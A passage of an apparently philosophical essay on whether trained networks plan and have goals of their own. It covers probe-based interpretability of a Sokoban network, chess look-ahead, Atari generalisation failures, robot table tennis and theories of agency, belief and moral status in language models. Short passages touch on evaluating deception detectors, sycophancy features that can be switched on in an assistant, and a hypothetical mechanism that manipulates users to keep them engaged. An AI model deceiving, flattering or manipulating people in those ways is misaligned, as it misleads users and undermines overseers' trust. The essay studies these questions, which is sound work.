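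Nobody gave the network a procedure for comparing routes, yet it behaved as if it had one, solving more levels when the researchers made it wait before its first move. A large collection of rules of thumb might also work better with more time, so this behaviour did not settle whether the network planned.

### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to study a DRC network. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activity. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. They trained another to predict whether the player would step onto the square and, if so, from which side. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

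Call the list of numbers at a square g. For each answer k, the probe learns another list of the same length, w_k. It multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results to get a score:

s_k = w_k · g

The probe then outputs the answer with the highest score. Suppose each square had only two numbers, with g = (1, 2), w_left = (2, 0) and w_right = (0, 2). The scores would be 2 for left and 4 for right, so the probe would output "right".

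A probe that is too powerful might compute a plan itself instead of finding one in the network. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by using small probes, with 160 parameters, that read one square at a time. Probes that read the board instead of the network's activity did far worse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a safeguard for more powerful probes, which must predict every step of a plan at once so that they cannot work out later steps from their earlier answers.

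When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. They could see several routes form at once, some growing forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one level, the network's first route was blocked, and a longer one replaced it. In another, the network switched the target for one of the boxes. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves at the start, the decoded plans increasingly matched its later behaviour.

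They then intervened on the activity. To make a square look like "left" to the probe, they added the list for "left" to the numbers there:

g' = g + w_left

In the two-number example, g' is (3, 2), so the scores become 6 for left and 4 for right, and the probe's output is now "left". The arithmetic guarantees that the score for "left" will rise, but the network may still behave as before.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They added the list for "never" to squares on the short route, and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this for the player's route, the network took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. When they did it for a box's route, the figure was 56 to 81 per cent. Lists from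 untrained probes, scaled to a similar size, worked in 28 to 34 per cent of attempts for the player's route and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's. Disturbing the network was therefore sometimes enough to change its route, but this does not explain most of the effect.

### Why a causal role matters

A probe may read something from a network's activity that the network never uses. Similarly, a speedometer shows a car's speed, but pushing the needle by hand will not make the car go faster.

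In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested whether altering a network's activity to change a probe's answer would change the network's action accordingly. One probe predicted which box the network would move next and scored 74 out of 100 on F1, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, but altering its answer changed the action in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Their probe for the direction of each box scored 86, and altering its answer changed the action in 49 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent when they counted a success if the box could be steered in any one of the three other directions. Some of the failures were pushes that would have left a box stuck.

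Accurate decoding therefore supports at most the claim that some activity represents a box's route. The interventions also support the claim that the network uses this activity as a representation of the route, because when researchers change which route it represents, the box usually takes the new one.

The plan also helps explain why waiting improves the network's play. Taufeeque and colleagues report that when the network was given six extra steps before its first move, its success rate rose by 4.7 per cent, and its decoded plan became longer and more accurate during the wait. The benefit was greater on levels with longer solutions. Without the wait, the network tended to push the first box on to its target about four steps too early in levels where that box could block the others. The network also sometimes delayed without prompting by walking in circles at the start of a level, and its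 plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times.

### How connection strengths build the plan

Probes show that a plan is there but not how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. Each of the 32 numbers at a square belongs to a channel, a map of that number across the whole board. Many channels hold parts of the plan directly. In a channel for "right", a high value at a square means a box on that square will go right.

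Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels and counted 59 among the network's 96. When they erased what the path channels carried over from earlier moments, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

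The network extends its plan using kernels, small blocks of connection strengths that it applies identically at every square. In a simplified version, one kernel takes each square's value for "right" and adds the value of the square on its left, up to a maximum of 1. If a box stands at the left end of an empty row, the values go from 1, 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 0, 0 and then to 1, 1, 1, 0, so the planned route gets one square longer each time. Other kernels extend routes backwards from targets or take them round corners.

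Obstacles produce negative values, which the kernels pass back along the route. This weakens the route and lets another emerge. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

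This mechanism includes part of a model of the environment, since the kernels encode where a box will be after each move. Nobody supplied that model or told the network to build one. The network also has channels for the locations of the targets and the routes to them, so one cannot conclude that a network lacks represented goals just because its training was model-free. Dreyfus may still be right that model-free learning can produce skill without such goals.

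Some of the preferences an observer would attribute to the network don't correspond to any such state. The network tends to choose shorter routes, and its training included a small penalty for every step. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't represent the length of a route. Shorter routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Saying that the network prefers short routes is therefore like the remark that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. Saying that it plans to push a particular box right, however, refers to a state that researchers can locate and change.

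It is less clear whether the network searches, in the sense of comparing several plans and choosing the best. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such a comparison and found none, though they had little confidence in that result. The later discovery that routes suppress one another makes some form of comparison more likely.

The 2025 study also bears on the argument from proportionality. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks that had started training from different random connection strengths, and found path channels and plan-extending kernels in all of them. A list of one network's connection strengths would leave out what the five have in common. These common features are part of the networks' mechanisms, so a mechanist like Rupert, who accepts inner goal states, can welcome the result, but it is harder to accept for anyone who hoped to explain skill by connection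 strengths instead of plans.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

People solve Sokoban puzzles by thinking ahead, so Dreyfus might not be surprised that a network needs plans to solve them. Chess is a harder case for him, because he held that a master can respond to a position without analysing it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the separate search through possible moves that the program normally uses. The network alone proposes a move in a single pass, much as Dreyfus's master does, and reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

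Jenner and colleagues tested the chess network on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network could not. A probe of the network's activity could predict the best move two turns ahead, meaning the player's own next move after the opponent's reply, with 92 per cent accuracy. They also replaced the activity at single squares with activity from a slightly altered position. This was unusually damaging at the square where that later move would land. In one layer, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The network therefore used information about a later move to choose the present one. The researchers chose puzzles that seemed to demand look-ahead, and they do not claim that the network uses it in every position.

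Later work showed that look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the same network would make if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output was different. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe play, and most of the right moves involved a sacrifice. Altering the network's activity to counteract this tendency led it to solve 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. A plan inside a network can therefore influence the output without determining it.

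### Familiar games with small changes

Other trained networks seem to have learned much less about their tasks than you would expect from their scores. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, took networks that played Atari video games well and tested them on altered versions, most of which were easier. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the opponent's paddle stood still while the ball travelled towards the trained player. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stopped. In Kangaroo, where a mother climbs to reach her joey, the researchers removed the monkeys and coconuts that could kill her. In Boxing, they changed only the colour of the player's boxer.

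The table gives typical scores before and after each change for networks trained by two model-free methods, PPO and IMPALA.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |

IMPALA was the most robust of the standard methods, but even its scores fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested on people. More than 120 people each practised one of these games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version. Average human scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games.

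In the original Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a network can use the paddle's height as a guide to the ball's height, as long as the paddle keeps moving. Maps of which parts of the screen affected the network's choices had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so most people would have thought the network was following the ball. Blüml and colleagues say that in Kangaroo, the networks put killing enemies before rescuing the joey. The networks scored almost nothing when there were no enemies left.

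A fall in score shows that a network relied on something the researchers changed, but finding out what takes further work. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because the people had years of experience with objects and games, while each network had trained on one version of one game. A change could also raise the score, as in the shooting game StarGunner, where the IMPALA network's score rose from about 167,000 to about 878,000 when the flying enemies stopped moving.

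A likely reason these networks did so much worse than the one that plays Sokoban is that their training was less varied. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the Sokoban network on 900,000 levels with the walls, boxes and targets in different places, so a shortcut that depended on one layout would soon have failed. The Atari networks played against the same opponent, or crossed the same road, every time. The learning method cannot be the whole reason for the difference, because Taufeeque and colleagues also used IMPALA.

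### Dreyfus's prediction about generalisation

Dreyfus predicted that networks without human bodies would respond to different similarities than people do. The PPO network that played Pong fits his description very well, because it relied on the opponent's paddle much as the imagined serve-predicting network relied on the server's shadow.

The Sokoban network fits Dreyfus's view less well. It has no body, yet it formed sensible plans in levels with extra boxes and targets. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the strengths of its plan-extending kernels by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. Dreyfus could answer that Sokoban, like chess, is a game that a disembodied being could master. He could add that people had laid out the network like the board and chosen its rewards. Both points are fair, but in making the second he would concede that designers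 can supply some of the constraints he thought came from having a human body.

A physical sport is a better test. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) describes Ace, a robot whose control system Sony AI trained by model-free reinforcement learning. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* (2026) reports that in matches in April 2025, Ace beat three of five elite players but lost to both professionals it faced. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026, Ace beat seven ranked professionals under official rules, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world.

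Ace can also change its stroke in a split second when the ball clips the net. If it relied only on a shortcut like the one in Pong, professionals would probably have found a way to exploit that, since they deliberately vary their spin, speed and placement. Ace has a body, but some of its information about the ball comes from equipment that measures spin directly, which no human player has. The match results show how well Ace plays, but not whether its network contains anything like the plans in Sokoban.

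Humanoid robots are less accomplished so far. In August 2026 a humanoid built by the company Galbot played singles against the former tennis champion Zheng Jie. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) reports that it exchanged forehands and backhands with her, fell on its back after a high, looping ball, and got up within seconds. The same weekend, another humanoid kept up a 20-stroke table tennis rally with the Olympic champion Ding Ning. Luo Ping, who led one of the competing teams, told the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (*对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手*, 2026) that Ding's shots went much farther to either side than those the system was used to from training. To his surprise, the robot reached many of them with long strides. His own team had collected over a hundred hours of data from human coaches and professionals, so a robot may pick up people's sense of how to play from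 their recorded movements as well as from the shape of its body.

Dreyfus was right that a high score does not show that a network has learned the similarities people care about. But his claim that a network needs a body like ours to acquire our skills now looks too strong, at least for competitive table tennis against people.

### Two descriptions of one process

The Sokoban studies are a detailed example of how explaining behaviour by plans can fit with explaining it by connection strengths. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle, the internal state that carries it. In the Sokoban network, the vehicle is a pattern of activity in the path channels, and the content is that a box will go right from one square and down from another. Researchers found the pattern by examining the network's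 activity, and found how it grows by examining the connection strengths. They did not have to add a planner to explain the mechanism, and they could still call the pattern a plan once they understood how it worked.

Williams and colleagues also point out that mechanisms have several levels, and that the lower ones are no more real than the higher ones. We can explain why a box went the long way round by citing the plan, and explain why the plan took that route by citing the kernels and the wall that blocked the alternative. These explanations compete only if one of them is false, as "it was following the ball" would be for a network that followed the paddle.

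The path channels are parts of the network, so an explanation that cites their content is subpersonal, even when the descriptions agree in this way. Finding a plan in these channels does not show that the network as a whole can adopt, defend or give up a goal, as a tennis player can.

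## Whether a trained network is a subject with goals of its own

A tennis player can adopt or reject a target that her coach suggests. A network does not have a goal of its own just because its trainers set it a target when they decide what to reward, or because states inside it, such as the Sokoban network's plans, may steer what it does. Ward (2025) points out in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that a system trained by reward may not adopt the reward as its goal, and a plan inside a network might belong to only a part of it.

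### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks what a system needs to be the most basic kind of agent. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that behaviour is action if a system has learned to produce it in response to an inner state, partly because that state is correlated with something in the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, and so does AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learned to output "panda" when a certain pattern of activity occurred, because that pattern was correlated with pictures of pandas. Butlin thinks AlexNet pursues no goal, so Dretske's condition must be too easy to meet.

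AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct output for each input, and nothing the network does affects which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a number, the reward, and its action helps to determine the situation it faces next. It can therefore learn to do something unrewarding now because of what this makes possible later. A method called Q-learning shows how. The system stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

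R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose walking round a box brings no reward and has an estimated value of 0, but leads to a square from which the best push has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for walking round the box goes up.

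On Butlin's account, something is an agent if it has learned to produce some of its outputs through a process sensitive to this kind of usefulness. The Sokoban network is therefore an agent, and so is the Pong network that followed the wrong paddle. A language model trained only to predict the next word is not, because its outputs during training do not affect its later inputs. Developers now usually train such models further by reinforcement learning, and his argument does not rule out that those models are agents.

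On Butlin's account, agency therefore depends on a system's history. If someone used supervised learning to train a second network to copy every move of the Sokoban network, Butlin would say that the copy was not an agent. The original would remain an agent even after its training ended. He compares this with biology, where a heart has the function of pumping because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped.

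But suppose the copy had exactly the same connection strengths. The same plans would form in it, and researchers could redirect its boxes in the same way, yet only the original would have a goal. Butlin similarly thinks that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. History may well explain why we can judge a system's behaviour as a success or a failure, but it cannot explain a difference between what the two networks do now, because there is none. Butlin also says that his account is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so an agent in his sense may still lack the kind of goals the tennis player has.

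Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons. On this view, a system that rejects a route because its model predicts a dead end has represented a fact that counts against the route and acted on it. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that this is only what psychologists call goal-directed control, which devaluation experiments test for. He thinks a reason has to be, or be based on, a personal-level state. Otherwise, calculations in a person's motor system that she can neither experience nor reflect on might count as her acting intentionally.

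The objection is convincing for people, but less so for a system that does little except search ahead, because the system isn't part of a larger subject whose reasons we could contrast with its calculations. One could conclude that the system itself has the reasons, or that nobody does.

### Intentions without planning

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a system can have intentions without planning ahead. They compare model-free systems, which react to situations as they have learned to, with fast, intuitive human thinking. People act intentionally out of habit, so speed and lack of planning do not rule out intention.

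Ashton and Franklin use a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A system's reward might play the part of the want. Training makes actions that tend to lead to the reward more likely, and Ashton and Franklin suggest that this could play the part of the belief, though they admit that they may be stretching the word "belief". They also hold that anyone who intends an end intends the necessary means. A recommender system trained to keep people watching might therefore intend to change their tastes, if it can succeed only by doing so.

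Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free system may have intentions only when we consider it together with its training environment. But a tennis player's intentions can change while her training stays the same, as when she agrees to lose the next point. The comparison with habit is also weaker than it looks. They rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that an intentional action requires a relevant conscious intention, present or past. The player once decided to learn the shot, but in the network's case the trainers made that decision.

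They assume that a model-free system cannot predict the effects of its actions, but the Sokoban network is model-free and learned to predict where a box will be after each push. This strengthens the case that it intends to move the box, but it also means that the network is not an example of intention without planning.

### Who decides what counts as success

Dreyfus remarked that in a simulation of learning, the researcher defines what counts as success, whereas an animal has its own satisfactions. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) develops a similar thought into an argument about language models, setting three conditions for autonomous agency. An agent must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Its norms must come from this process, so that things are good or bad for it according to whether they help it keep going. And it must be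 the source of its interactions with the environment, adjusting them in light of those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, sugar keeps the metabolism running, and the bacterium changes its movement to reach more sugar. Barandiaran and Almendros extend the account to people, whose habits form an identity that they sustain by acting. For example, a philosopher struggles over a sentence because writing well is part of who she is.

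One argument against treating a language model as an agent uses three conditions: an agent must maintain itself, set its own goals, and be a source of its interactions with its surroundings. On this argument, a language model fails the first because people build and maintain it, and the second because its training minimises an error that people defined. It meets the third only in part because it waits for a prompt, although adding memory, tools and planning makes it more of a source of what happens.

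One of their supporting observations, that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to, now looks too strong. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah, describes a case in which the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect, then immediately corrected itself and apologised without anyone pointing out the error.

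The main argument depends on whether a goal that comes from outside can become one's own. Parents often choose a child's sport, and evolution made praise and victory pleasant to her, yet winning can still become her goal. What seems to matter is that she can later decide that winning is worth less than her health, or give up tennis for the cello. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, contrast this with current artificial agents, which form plans and intermediate goals but mostly receive their final goals from people. They do not think that agency in general requires goals to come from outside, so the contrast could disappear. Ward counts the ability to change one's aims by reflecting on them as part of being a person, and knew of no work that had tested AI systems for it.

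A network that only plays Sokoban could not pass such a test, because its only input is the board and so no one can give it a reason to leave the boxes alone. Researchers can overwrite its plan, but that is like moving the player's arm, not like giving her a reason to act by telling her that her opponent is injured.

### Five dimensions of agency

The disagreement so far is partly about which abilities deserve the name "agency". Dung proposes to stop looking for a single one and to describe each system along five dimensions:

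| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Whether the system keeps seeking certain states in varied conditions, and whether it chooses actions by the value of their outcomes |
| Autonomy | Whether it starts its own activity, and how much it relies on learning |
| Efficacy | How far it can affect the world without help |
| Planning | How far ahead it can act for the sake of later results |
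| Intentionality | Whether it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons |

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has little efficacy but may score high on every other dimension. Dung thinks that a language model without added tools lacks efficacy, and lacks autonomy because it does nothing until prompted. A reinforcement learner that plays video games acts without being prompted, but affects only a virtual world.

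The lowest level of goal-directedness requires only that attributing a goal helps us predict, understand or control behaviour. All living things meet this condition, and Dennett's chess program probably does too, even if nothing inside it corresponds to getting its queen out early. At the other end, Dung proposes that a system can act intentionally if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He rightly leaves open whether all this is necessary, since a dog that fetches its lead seems to want a walk without examining its motives.

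Under his scheme, one can agree that the Sokoban network plans but deny that it acts for reasons. The scheme sets no threshold on the last dimension for when a system's goals become its own. Language models are the most interesting artificial case, because people can tell them things, ask them why they did something, and give them a new aim in a sentence.

### Whether one belief predicts many answers

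If a language model has beliefs, its answers to different questions about the same thing should fit together. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models for this. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. They gave each model 16 separate prompts for every case, using three to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a yes-or-no decision.

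Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one prompt, the rule might be to act if the probability of illness is above one third. In another, missing a real case might count as twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third might offer a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if she is not. A model that puts the probability at 40 per cent should act in the first two cases and take the bet, which is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average.

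Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case by a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They assumed that the chance of a "yes" to decision j rises with z according to

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and β_j is positive. This restriction is important because a sufficiently complicated rule could squeeze almost any set of answers out of one number. They estimated z from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict its decisions, then did the reverse.

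For the more capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also tended to act only at higher confidence when the decision was worded as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest model. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate for an area and a wording not used to fit the rule. Adding a second number did not detectably improve them.

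This is a better reason to speak of belief than the fact that a model can say "I believe". It also bears on the argument of Ramsey and colleagues, since these networks store everything they have learned in shared connection strengths and still behave as if they had particular degrees of belief. But Smolin and Wilder did not look for the number inside the models, and they accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They studied only single decisions about yes-or-no facts. They also told the models in the prompts what to aim for, so the results are evidence about beliefs and following instructions, but little evidence about whether a model has goals that nobody gave it.

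### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

Without such instructions, the task is much harder. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) notes that knowing any two of beliefs, desires and actions helps us work out the third. We can often guess what an animal wants, such as food, safety or a mate, and so infer its beliefs from its movements. But we may know neither what a language model wants nor what it believes.

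The Pong network's behaviour, for example, fits two rival explanations. The network may have aimed to hit the ball and used the opponent's paddle as a sign of where the ball was, or it may have aimed only to keep level with that paddle. Under either explanation, it would play well in the ordinary game and fail once the opponent's paddle stopped moving.

Smith and colleagues add two difficulties particular to language models. First, a model's apparent beliefs change easily with the prompt, and describing a situation to it can lead it to play a part. If it says something false after reading an elaborate story, it may have been persuaded, be acting a character, or be trying to mislead. Second, in pure conversation a model only produces text, so its statements can't be compared with its other actions, as they can when a person says a safe is empty and then hides the key. If the model contradicts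 itself, the two statements alone don't show which one it believes. Models that use tools offer better evidence, because their actions can conflict with what they say.

This makes a single striking sentence, such as a model's statement that it wants to survive, very weak evidence of a goal. It doesn't show that language models lack goals, since people's beliefs are also somewhat indeterminate. For example, someone can say she left her keycard at home without having any definite place in mind.

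### What the goals would belong to

Attributing a belief or goal, even on good evidence, requires saying what has it. In the tennis example, it is obviously the player who wants to win. But thousands of copies of a language model's weights may be running at once, each in a different conversation. Ward asks whether, if such a model met the conditions for being a person, each copy would be a separate person or all of them would be the same one. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say even what the system is, since the text, the network's operations and the hardware are all candidates.

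Smolin and Wilder found some evidence for treating the running copies of a model separately. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Copies that had reasoned separately still tended to agree, so some of a model's beliefs seem to belong to the weights and some to the particular conversation.

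Marks and colleagues describe a third candidate, a character that the network generates. A language model first learns to predict text of all kinds, and to do this well it has to model the people and characters who appear in it. Further training then refines one character, which they call the Assistant. On their view, someone who talks to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story, and it is the character that has the preferences and beliefs. As evidence, they report that features active when a network processes text about sycophantic people also make the Assistant sycophantic when researchers switch them on.

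It is unclear whether all of an assistant's goals belong to the character the network plays. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other extreme, the network is an alien agent with its own goals, and the character is a mask. Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose among characters. For example, if training rewarded keeping users engaged, the mechanism might switch characters whenever a user seemed bored, even though no character aimed to keep users engaged.

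One of their experiments is hard to interpret on any of these views. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless sum about dice and a program for poisoning a city's water. When the model completed the message, the coin selected the sum 88 per cent of the time and the poisoning program 1 per cent of the time. Over 50 variations, the model generally favoured the tasks that the Assistant prefers, while the same network before its further training chose almost evenly. The model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, so either the preference belongs to more than the character or the character's preferences affect text written in other voices. But when the researchers gave another Claude model a request for a poem about cats outside the format of a dialogue, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer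 file, which one would not expect from an agent that was only playing the Assistant.

Which explanations are personal and which are subpersonal depends on what we take the subject to be. If the Assistant is the subject, the network's mechanisms relate to it somewhat as the player's brain relates to her. If the whole network is the subject, the Assistant is one of the processes inside it, and "the Assistant wants to help" is a subpersonal explanation. That claim might even resemble "Hamlet wants revenge", which is true in the play although nobody on the stage wants revenge. The comparison is imperfect because the Assistant's choices can have real effects when it controls software, but this shows only that the Assistant is a pattern with causes and effects. The question doesn't arise for game-playing networks trained from scratch, because they have learned no human characters to play.

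### Agency and moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Dung says the dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant conscious experiences. Dung cites Peter Singer and Martha Nussbaum among the supporters of this view. Other writers, including Shelly Kagan, Jonathan Birch and François Kammerer, have expressed sympathy for the view that some form of agency is enough, even without consciousness.

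It may matter morally whether a personal-level explanation of a system is literally true. Trapping the queen of Dennett's chess program wronged no one, because there was no subject whose plan was frustrated. If an artificial system really has goals of its own, blocking them might harm it.

A trained network may literally have goals without being a subject to whom they matter. According to interpretationists, a system has a belief or desire if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as rational and as having that belief or desire. On this view, a fairly simple machine could have real goals. Dung, who does not commit himself to the agency view, argues that minimal goal-directedness cannot be sufficient for moral status, since it does not make a system's interests matter to it. Long-term planning adds interests, including perhaps an interest in not being destroyed,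 but it does not make them matter morally either. The most promising candidate for a sufficient condition is the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them, because a being that does this has begun to care about them.

People who think a subject must be conscious can object that endorsing a goal is only more information processing unless caring about it feels like something to the system. A system could review, rank and defend its goals without anything being good or bad from its point of view. Defenders of the agency view can answer that this objection assumes the disputed claim that only felt concerns count. The disagreement is about ethics as well as minds, and experiments on what a system can do will not resolve it.

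Marks and colleagues recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status for a different reason. A network that models the Assistant on human beings may also model it as resenting bad treatment, and the Assistant may then act resentfully when treated badly. This is a reason for caution whether or not anyone is being mistreated, so it is not evidence that anyone is.

Skilled performance alone is very little evidence that a trained network is a subject with goals of its own. When the robot Ace beats a ranked table tennis professional, this shows that its control system can cope with spin, speed and surprise, but not that Ace wants to win, could decide that winning was not worth it, or would mind losing. Even people can briefly perform skilfully without experiencing what they are doing, as when a cellist plays through what he later calls a blackout. But the cellist chose the concert,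 can care afterwards about how it went, and may be in pain if his shoulder is injured. His moral status rests on facts like these, and he would have it even if he had never learned to play.
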